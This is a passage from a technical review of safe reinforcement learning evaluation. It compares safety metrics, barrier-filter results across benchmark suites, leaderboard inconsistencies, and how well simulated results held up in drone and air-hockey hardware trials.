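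In the formulas, $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if step $t$ of episode $i$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. $C_i$ is the total cost of episode $i$, $d$ is the budget of 25, $N$ is the number of episodes and $T_i$ is the length of episode $i$. $\bar C_k$ is the average cost in epoch $k$, $K$ is the number of epochs, and $N_{\text{over}}$ is the number of episodes over budget. $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the ten episodes form one epoch.

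| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | $\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}$ | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| Share of steps | $\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}\,/\,\sum_i T_i$ | 2.4% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Share of episodes with any violation | $\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[\sum_t v_{i,t}>0]$ | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of episodes over budget | $\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[C_i>d]$ | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of epochs over budget | $\frac1K\sum_k \mathbf 1[\bar C_k>d]$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
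| Size of breach | $\frac{1}{N_{\text{over}}}\sum_i \max(0,\,C_i-d)$ | – | 215 | – |

Policy C has the lowest raw count even though it spends a fifth of its time in violation. Policy B has the smallest share of episodes with any violation, but it is the only policy with an episode over budget. All three score perfectly on the share of epochs over budget, because B's one over-budget episode is averaged with the others in its epoch.

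Real results show the same effect. On a task where a simulated racing car has to reach goals among hazards, Zhang and colleagues' best method had an average cost of 22.0, below the budget of 25, but 34% of its training episodes went over budget.

The period that a measure covers can matter more than its formula. Two studies, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Belouadah and colleagues, trained PPO-Lagrangian on a task in which a car presses buttons. Both used OmniSafe, a library of safe RL algorithms, with a budget of 25 and five seeds. Zhang and colleagues report an average cost of 84 over all of training, while Belouadah and colleagues report 25.8 over the last 100 epochs. Differences in settings may account for some of the gap, but a policy that starts out unsafe and improves would produce the same pattern.

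The size of a breach can mean two things. Zhang and colleagues measure how far an episode's cost exceeds the budget. Kushwaha and Biron report the lowest value of the barrier function, which shows how far the system went past a physical limit. A drone that is 1 millimetre too low for 200 steps has a large breach by the first measure and a tiny one by the second.

Zhang and colleagues' figures also do not fit their own formula, which averages the size of breach over only the episodes that exceeded the budget. For one method on the button task, 74.2% of episodes were over budget, the size of breach was 21.9 and the average cost was 44.8. Under the formula, the excess averaged over all episodes would be 0.742 × 21.9 = 16.3. But it must be at least 19.8, because the average cost is 19.8 above the budget of 25 and includes episodes under budget, which lower it. The figures fit an average over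 all episodes instead. In that case, the average breach among episodes over budget was about 30, and anyone who compared 21.9 with another study's average over breaching episodes would underestimate how far this method exceeded the budget.

Belouadah and colleagues also introduce "time to safety", the number of epochs from the start of a breach until the average cost is back within budget. On a simulated humanoid, their method took 2.3 epochs where small policy changes had little effect on cost and 6.2 where they had a large effect. These times can be compared only between studies that use the same number of steps per epoch.

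### A barrier filter on two suites

Kushwaha and Biron ran the same method on both safe-control-gym and Safety-Gymnasium, which makes it possible to check whether its standing carries over. Their method adds a safety filter to SAC without requiring equations of motion. It learns a Koopman model, which describes nonlinear motion with linear equations by adding extra quantities to the state. They used 32 extra quantities, each of which measures how close the state is to a reference point, and fitted the model to 10,000 transitions from random actions. If $z$ is the extended state, the model predicts

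$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t + B u_t .$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action $u$, the filter can quickly find the closest action that satisfies

$$h(Az_t+Bu_t) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(z_t) + \rho ,$$

where $h$ is the barrier function, as in SafeCARL. The margin $\rho$ is the value that 95% of the model's errors in predicting $h$ did not exceed on held-out data.

The study compared the filter with plain SAC, SAC with a penalty for violations and SAC-Lagrangian, using three seeds for each. On safe-control-gym it also included a single run of LQR. The table ranks the filter by violation rate and by cost, with the safest method first:

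| Task | Violation rate | Place | Cost | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole stabilisation | 0% | 1st of 5 | 9.6 | Joint 4th of 5 |
| Cart-pole tracking | 0% | 1st of 5 | 23.9 | 3rd of 5 |
| Quadrotor stabilisation | 0.4% | 2nd of 5 | 1.3 | 3rd of 5 |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0.4% | 1st of 5 | 32.3 | 4th of 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.8% | 1st of 4 | 191 | 1st of 4 |
| Walker | 37.0% | 3rd of 4 | 66 | 2nd of 4 |

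The benchmark on which the filter works best depends on the measure used. Its violation rate is very good on safe-control-gym and worse on Walker, but its cost is mediocre on safe-control-gym and better on Safety-Gymnasium.

Cost and violation rate should agree much more closely. On quadrotor tracking, every SAC method except the filter has a cost about 250 times its violation rate, as one would expect if each violating step adds 1 to the cost. The filter's violation rate of 0.4% would then give a cost of 1, but its cost is 32.3, slightly higher than that of plain SAC and equivalent to violations on 13% of steps. On HalfCheetah, the cost is lower than the violation rate implies, since a rate of 82.8% would give a cost of 828 and not 191.

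The claim of zero violations on the cart-pole needs the same caution. In stabilisation, the filter has the same cost as plain SAC, which violated the constraint on 23% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron also report a lowest barrier value of 1.94, but with limits at ±0.2 metres, the cart's distance to the nearer limit cannot exceed 0.2. It would explain all these cart-pole figures if the filter and the calculation of its violation rate used a much wider limit than the environment's cost does, but the paper does not mention one.

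Kushwaha and Biron attribute the filter's difficulties on Safety-Gymnasium to prediction error. The margin $\rho$ was 0.0009 on the cart-pole and 0.0013 on the quadrotor, but 0.70 on Walker and 1.78 on HalfCheetah. When Walker's and HalfCheetah's feet hit the ground, their speed changes suddenly in ways the linear model cannot predict. The margins are not directly comparable, because the cart-pole's is a distance while Walker's and HalfCheetah's are speeds.

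A large margin can still make the condition impossible to meet. With $\eta = 0.9$, a Walker running 0.5 below its speed limit must slow down enough that the model predicts it will be 0.75 below the limit one step later. If no action can achieve this, the filter relaxes the condition and its guarantee no longer holds. Kushwaha and Biron observed frequent relaxation on both runners, which is a more convincing explanation than their claim that the condition becomes trivial once the robot is far above the limit, because its right-hand side turns negative. A robot 8 above the limit must still slow to at most 0.1 above it after one step.

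SAC-Lagrangian's ranking also changed between suites. On cart-pole stabilisation, its return was 34, compared with 88.5 for plain SAC, and it violated the constraint on 20% of steps. On Walker, it was the safest method, with violations on 3.3% of steps, and its return was slightly higher than the filter's.

These reversals cannot be attributed to the suites alone, because the constraints and training lengths also differed. The cart-pole tasks limit position, while the runners' tasks limit speed. Training lasted 150,000 steps on the cart-pole, 500,000 on the quadrotor and a million on the runners. The study also describes no added disturbance, so it cannot show whether a method's robustness to noise carries over from one suite to another.

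### A leaderboard with a single source

Public leaderboards put results in one list, but a shared list does not guarantee shared conditions. The ranking mentioned earlier, Wizwand's *Stabilization on Safe-Control-Gym Quadrotor Stab Observation Uncertainty*, displays seven methods in order of average return:

| Method | Average return | Average risk, as displayed | Place by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
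| PPOL | 164 | 13 | 7th |
| Fuz-PPOL | 161 | 7 | Joint 4th |
| Fuz-CPPO | 156 | 7 | Joint 4th |
| RAMU | 146 | 6 | 3rd |
| Fuz-CUP | 142 | 5 | Joint 1st |
| CUP | 139 | 5 | Joint 1st |
| CPPO | 131 | 9 | 6th |

All seven pairs of numbers match the results of Wan and colleagues, so the list comes from one paper's comparison, not from independent groups. Wan and colleagues used the same test for every method, which makes the list fairer than it might otherwise be. But the method at the top of the list has the highest risk.

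The paper gives PPOL's risk as 0.13, while the leaderboard displays 13 without a percentage sign. If another group submitted a controller that violates the constraint 20% of the time and entered its risk as 0.2, it would appear far safer than every listed method, although it is more dangerous than all of them.

A new entry could also rank first because it was tested under easier conditions. Kushwaha and Biron's plain SAC achieved a return of 196 on quadrotor stabilisation, which would put it well ahead of PPOL, but they describe no noise in the quadrotor's readings. Wizwand labels each entry with its numbers of episodes and seeds, which would not reveal a difference in noise.

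Copying results by hand is also risky because papers contain errors. In the main table of Zhang and colleagues' study, the Car Push results for three algorithms are the same as the appendix's results for a different task, Car Goal. For two of the three algorithms, the labels of the two baseline methods are also swapped. A leaderboard could therefore show different results for the same method on the same task, depending on which table its editor used.

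### Can the numbers be adjusted?

A common remedy is to normalise returns, so that 0 stands for a poor controller and 1 for a good one:

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}} - J_{\text{low}}} .$$

Normalising puts tasks on a common scale, but the scores depend on the two reference controllers. For example, the Koopman filter returned 2,290 on HalfCheetah. With zero as the low reference, it scores 0.30 if the high reference is plain SAC and 0.80 if it is FOCOPS, which returned 2,871 within budget in Belouadah and colleagues' tests. FOCOPS is a more sensible reference because plain SAC breaks the speed limit almost all the time, so no safe controller could be expected to match its return. Normalising also doesn't correct for differences in noise or constraints.

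Ranking methods within each task avoids the problem of scale but ignores the size of the differences between methods. On quadrotor stabilisation, the violation rates of Kushwaha and Biron's four learned controllers range from 0.3% to 0.6%, a difference of less than one step per episode between first and fourth place. On Walker, the rates range from 3.3% to 77.8%. Ranks also depend on which methods are included and, as the Koopman study showed, on the choice of safety measure.

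Dividing the return under noise by the return without it gives a measure of robustness that partly corrects for task difficulty, but it favours controllers that perform badly even without noise. One of Kushwaha and Biron's Walker policies returned about 26 instead of 2,607 when a stricter filter overrode it on 85% of steps. Noise can do little to lower the return of a policy that barely walks, so its ratio could be close to 1.

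The ratio of a controller's score with noise to its score without noise works badly when scores are negated costs, because their best value is zero. A drop from −1 to −2 doubles the penalty, while a drop from −50 to −60 increases it by only a fifth, although the loss is ten times as large. For safety, the ratio is undefined if a controller has no violations without noise. The change in violation rate, in percentage points, avoids that problem.

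Plotting return against risk keeps the two measures separate. One controller is clearly worse than another if it is no better on either measure and worse on at least one. On the leaderboard, this rules out CPPO, CUP and Fuz-CPPO. Choosing among the remaining methods, PPOL, Fuz-PPOL, RAMU and Fuz-CUP, requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. Belouadah and colleagues decide this in advance by highlighting the best return among methods within budget, which works as long as some method meets the budget.

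One weakness of the plot is that it doesn't rule out a robot that stands still, which may have the lowest risk. The position of a point also depends on how risk is measured. On quadrotor tracking, the Koopman filter would be plotted at 0.4% using its violation rate and at about 13% using its cost. Points from different studies can still be compared only if their test conditions match.

Rerunning every method in one set-up removes most of these mismatches, but the researcher's choices can still favour some methods over others. Narava and colleagues reran their baselines with the cost limit set to zero, to match CAPSULE's aim of avoiding all violations. No policy can have a cost below zero, so under that limit the multiplier that penalises cost in a Lagrangian method can never decrease, and the baselines face a different training problem from the one in their original papers. Their returns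 and violations in the CAPSULE study are therefore comparable with CAPSULE's, but not with published results for the same algorithms at a cost limit of 25.

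## Do results under simulated noise hold on real robots?

When two simulated benchmarks give conflicting results, a researcher can look up how each one injected its disturbances, but nobody chooses the size or form of the disturbances on a real robot. Safe-control-gym has had one direct test of whether its simulated results hold on real robots, a competition that took drone controllers from the simulator to a flight arena.

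### From perfect knowledge to a real drone

The *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, held at a robotics conference, attracted 36 teams, nine of which took part in the final phase. Each team wrote a controller to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, through a series of gates to a target. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe its five levels:

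| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New random values in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Known | Known | No |
| 1 | Random | Known | No |
| 2 | Random | Random | No |
| 3 | Random | Random | Yes |
| Hardware | Those of the real drone | Random | No |

At levels 1 and 2, a controller could learn the drone's mass in one episode and use it in the next. At level 3 the mass changed between episodes, so the controller had to be robust to the change or adapt in flight. Controllers received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. They sent target positions, speeds and accelerations to the drone 30 times a second, and a standard onboard controller turned these into motor commands.

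Safety and speed counted only in the last episode of each level. A flight with any collision or constraint violation did not qualify, and the three best qualifying teams received 20, 10 and 5 points. Another 20, 10 and 5 points went to the teams that used the least flight time and learning time across all episodes. The organizers had originally announced that they would also check for violations during learning.

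None of the three finalists used RL to fly the drone. H2, the winning team, joined the gates with smooth polynomial curves, replanned when a gate's exact position became known, and slowed the schedule when the drone fell behind. Ekuflie used a form of MPC that balances progress along a path against distance from it. USTC also planned smooth curves, and trained a neural network on 16 simulated flights to estimate the drone's mass from its height.

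### The order reversed in flight

| Team | Safety and speed, four simulated levels | Safety and speed, hardware | Efficiency, all levels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekuflie | 60 | 5 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC | 50 | 10 | 25 | 85 |

Of the three teams, Ekuflie scored best on safety and speed in simulation and H2 scored worst. The order was exactly the reverse on the real drone. Without its efficiency points, H2 would have finished third overall instead of first. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because a random reordering of three teams would produce it one time in six and the points come from single episodes.

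The flight times are more informative. Ekuflie's controller took 10 to 11.5 seconds in 100 simulated flights at level 3, but about 21 seconds on the real drone. USTC's time rose from about 12 seconds at the harder simulated levels to 15.9 seconds on the real course, which H2 finished in about 11 seconds.

The likely cause was computing time. In the simulator, the drone waits while the controller calculates, but a real drone keeps moving. A controller sending 30 commands a second has about 33 milliseconds to calculate each one. The competition software warned about slow controllers but did not cut them off. Ekuflie's optimiser missed its deadlines, so its controller fell back on a more cautious method, and USTC's controller lagged a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart. Randomising mass or gate positions in simulation would not have revealed either problem.

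A controller can have a small gap between simulation and reality without flying well. Over ten simulated and ten real flights, Ekuflie had the smallest position error of the three (0.21, 0.19 and 0.07 metres along the three axes, or about 0.29 metres in total), but it was also the slowest.

The competition provides less evidence about learning than its name suggests. Participants rated its relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5 and its relevance to learning at 3.1. One pointed out that the scoring penalised time spent learning, and another that the onboard controller left little room to correct errors in the model.

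### Student races

*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how two universities reused the system for courses. In Toronto, 21 master's students in eight teams had two weeks to write a path planner in simulation. The organisers kept the gates in place and shifted each obstacle by up to 0.2 metres in each horizontal direction. All eight teams completed the real course, although each had three attempts and only its fastest safe flight counted.

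The organisers then flew five of the teams' planners five times each. The drones deviated from their simulated positions by 9 centimetres on average, and the largest deviation in each flight averaged 31 centimetres. Obstacles could shift by at most 28 centimetres, along the diagonal, so a safety margin based only on the injected uncertainty would have been too small.

The gap also grew as students tried faster flights, and some aggressive trajectories that had succeeded in simulation crashed the real drone. The Technical University of Munich has run a similar course twice, with ten teams and an online leaderboard for the simulated races, but the article gives no measurements from its flights. For future versions, Teetaert and colleagues plan strict limits on computing time and warnings when a flight nears the limits of what the simulator models well.

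### Does a safety filter help in flight as it did in simulation?

The competition compared complete systems, so it cannot show whether one change to a learning method has the same effect in simulation and on real robots. *Safety Filtering While Training* comes closer, because it compares three changes to how PPO is trained to fly a figure of eight. The first passes every training action through the safety filter. The second subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the filter's correction. The third starts episodes only from states that the filter can keep safe.

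In simulation, they tested every combination of the three changes with five seeds each, and used the filter in all the main tests. Combining all three changes gave the highest return. This agrees with Yun and colleagues' finding that adding a filter only after training makes tracking worse.

On a real Crazyflie, they flew only the version with all three changes and ordinary PPO, with and without a penalty for constraint violations. Each controller made five flights. The table shows the best results for the combined version relative to ordinary PPO, where jerkiness is the rate at which the commands change:

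| Comparison | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Return, against PPO with no penalty | 7.3% higher | 20% higher |
| Return, against PPO with a penalty | 2.0% higher | 1.5% higher |
| Jerkiness, against PPO with no penalty | 75% lower | 35% lower |
| Jerkiness, against PPO with a penalty of 1 | 7.8% lower | 7% higher |

The ranking by return was the same in flight as in simulation, but the ranking by jerkiness reversed for the penalised version. The 1.5% advantage is small given only five flights. It also uses a different baseline from the 2.0% figure, because the penalty of 0.1, which gave the best return in simulation, was not flown. The flights can't show which of the three changes mattered, since none was tested separately in flight.

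The tasks differed too. The simulated controller set the thrust of all four rotors, while the real one chose only two tilt angles. Preparation for the real flights included training with randomised physics and Gaussian noise, and simulating the drone's onboard software. The results show that the combined method can work on hardware after such preparation, but not that its simulated score predicts the size of the gain on a real drone.

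The filter's guarantee also became weaker in flight. It requires a bound on its model's one-step prediction error. The largest error rose from 0.0205 in simulation to 0.1267 on the real drone, partly because the filter used a simpler model there. The authors considered many of the large errors outliers and set the bound at 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations. The largest measured error was therefore about 2.5 times the error the filter was designed to withstand.

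### A statistical guarantee meets a fan

A different approach is to train and test a policy in simulation until its failure rate is almost certainly low, then run it on the robot. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) did this for a cart-pole and a 3D quadrotor. The method improves a policy by trying random changes to its network's weights, then tests it on new random scenarios. It adds any scenario that causes a violation to the training set and resumes training. Once a policy passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and repeats these steps.

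The guarantee says that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios lead to a constraint violation or a return below a stated minimum. By the rare-violation formula from earlier, a run of 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The scenarios come from the simulator, with its physics.
- The starting state is equally likely to be anywhere in the verified region.
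- The disturbances follow the distribution used in the test.
- The episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

The 99% also applies to only one verification attempt, and the method may make many. If 20 successive policies each had a failure rate just above 1%, the chance that at least one passed would be about 18%. The paper describes no correction for this.

One version of the policy trained with 5% noise on its observations and noise on its actions equal to 1% of their physical limits, drawn afresh at every step. The observation noise is multiplicative, so a reading is

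$$y = x\,(1 + 0.05\,\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal draw. If the cart is 0.2 metres from the centre, the typical error is 1 centimetre. At the centre it is zero. The noise is thus weakest exactly where a well-stabilised cart-pole spends most of its time, while a real position sensor is usually no more accurate at zero than elsewhere.

The verified region had 6.14 times the volume of a mathematically certified region for the cart-pole, which has four dimensions, and 224 times the volume for the quadrotor, which has twelve. Both ratios correspond to an average increase of about 57% along each axis, so the two improvements are similar once the number of dimensions is taken into account.

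For the hardware tests, Curcio and colleagues compared the policies trained with and without noise with a linear controller that has a mathematical certificate. A powerful fan supplied the disturbance. Each cart-pole run lasted 20 seconds, and the ranges cover three starting positions:

| Controller | Settling time, no fan | Settling time, fan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.1–20.0 s | 2.4–19.4 s | 964–970 |
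| Trained without noise | 14.0–18.8 s | 18.2–20.0 s | 980–988 |
| Trained with noise | 1.2–1.7 s | 1.2–1.7 s | 987–996 |

The policy trained with noise settled more than ten times faster than the others in most runs, but returns differed by only about 3%, so return again failed to reflect an important difference. On the real quadrotor, the same policy tracked its waypoints most accurately with and without the fan. The policy trained without noise was faster but less accurate, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

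This is good evidence that simple simulated noise can prepare a policy for a disturbance unlike that noise. However, it comes from only two machines and apparently one trained policy per version. It also does not show that passing verification is what makes a policy safe on hardware, because Curcio and colleagues did not run the SAC policies that failed verification.

Passing verification was not enough to ensure that a policy worked in later tests. The first stage of training also produces a verified policy, but for a smaller region. The version of this policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole in the deployment test, and the versions trained with and without noise both failed to complete the quadrotor's route in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. The route may have taken the drone outside the smaller region, in which case the guarantee was still correct but too narrow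 to be useful. Gazebo was also an imperfect guide to real performance, since the three final controllers performed about equally well there but clearly differently on the real drone.

### Air hockey with hidden disturbances

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge at NeurIPS 2023 used industrial robot arms that play on a full-size table. According to *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024), teams developed their controllers in an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one that teams could not inspect and could test in only once a day. In the modified simulator, the arm had slightly different physics, readings were noisy, airflow disturbed the puck and the tracking system sometimes failed to detect it.

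The organisers then switched on one of these problems at a time. Observation noise had little effect because most teams filtered their readings, and errors in the arm's physics had little effect because a feedback controller corrected them. Loss of puck tracking and disturbances to the puck's motion caused most of the drop in performance. A benchmark that injected only Gaussian observation noise would not have tested either.

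The top three teams then played on the real table, where they all did considerably worse than in simulation. Gathering the observation, computing the action and executing it took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, a delay the simulator did not include. A motion that was safe in simulation could therefore be unsafe on the real arm. Because the organisers added a safety layer and tuned each controller by hand, they left the real games out of the official result.

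They nevertheless conclude that the modified simulator "closely predicts" real results. The evidence is limited to two recorded games between three teams. The team that won in simulation, which relied heavily on MPC, also did best on the real table, but two games are too few to show how well the simulator ranks the other teams.

### Errors that do not average out

The main errors on real robots often skew in one direction, depend on what the robot is doing or persist from one step to the next, unlike independent Gaussian noise.

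*Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares its policy for delay by training with delays of 4 to 36 milliseconds. Motors add further lag. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very small drones, cites a measured motor time constant of about 0.15 seconds and notes that simulators often assume motors respond immediately. With that time constant, a motor makes only about an eighth of a requested change in speed within a 20-millisecond control step.

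*Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) simulates noise of up to 2 degrees in the drone's joint angles and a sensor bias of up to 3 degrees. Bias can also change slowly. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in motion sensors, random latency and faulty rotor control among the real errors that a policy has to cope with.

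Aerodynamic forces depend on the drone's motion. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight* models drag as a force that opposes the motion and grows with the square of speed. This could explain part of why the gap grew with speed in the Toronto course. A steady wind acts more like a bias. With the fan on, Curcio and colleagues' noise-trained policy held the cart about 3 centimetres off target in two of the three tests, with a spread of only half a centimetre.

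Battery sag depends on the controller's own decisions, because voltage drops temporarily when the motors work hard, in addition to falling as the battery discharges. The drone therefore has the least spare thrust during its most demanding manoeuvres. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, modelled this in their training simulator and flew the resulting policies on a 38-gram Crazyflie. On a circle at 3.84 metres per second, a policy with a higher thrust limit and a voltage reading had 49% less tracking error than one with the standard limit and no reading.

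Most of that gain came from the higher limit. A policy with the higher limit but no voltage reading had about 40% less error than the standard one, and adding the reading cut the remaining error by 15.3%. All these policies trained with the battery model, so the comparison measures how much reading the voltage in flight helps, but not how badly a policy would do if its simulator had left the battery out.

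More accurate physics can narrow the gap between simulation and reality without added noise. *Crazyflow* (2026) presents a simulator based on measurements of real Crazyflies, including their onboard controllers. The paper reports a position gap at least 46% smaller than with two widely used simulators for the Crazyflie 2.1. The tests used the developers' own set of trajectories, so the improvement may differ in faster flight.

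### Why simulate at all?

Learning from scratch on a real robot would often be dangerous. In the simulated part of *Safety Filtering While Training*, PPO with neither a filter nor a penalty broke a constraint on 82.8% of its training steps. The three changes reduced this to 0.22%, which makes training on a real drone more plausible, but all the training in the paper was still done in simulation.

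Testing for rare failures also takes more robot time than most laboratories have. At 20 seconds per run, the 459 clean scenarios needed for a 1% guarantee would take more than two and a half hours, excluding cart-pole resets. Every new version of the policy would need the full set of runs again. The air hockey organisers evaluated each team on 1,000 simulated episodes per task, equivalent to 2.8 hours of play. Their hardware needed an engineer's supervision and could not support testing on that scale.

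Simulation can also repeat a disturbance exactly. In Curcio and colleagues' fan tests, the noise-trained policy's average position error was 3.1 centimetres when the cart started 0.1 metres from the centre. When the cart started 0.28 metres away, the error was 0.3 centimetres, the same as without the fan. The linear controller's error was also much lower at that distance. The fan may have pushed less hard in those runs, but nobody can replay the airflow to check.
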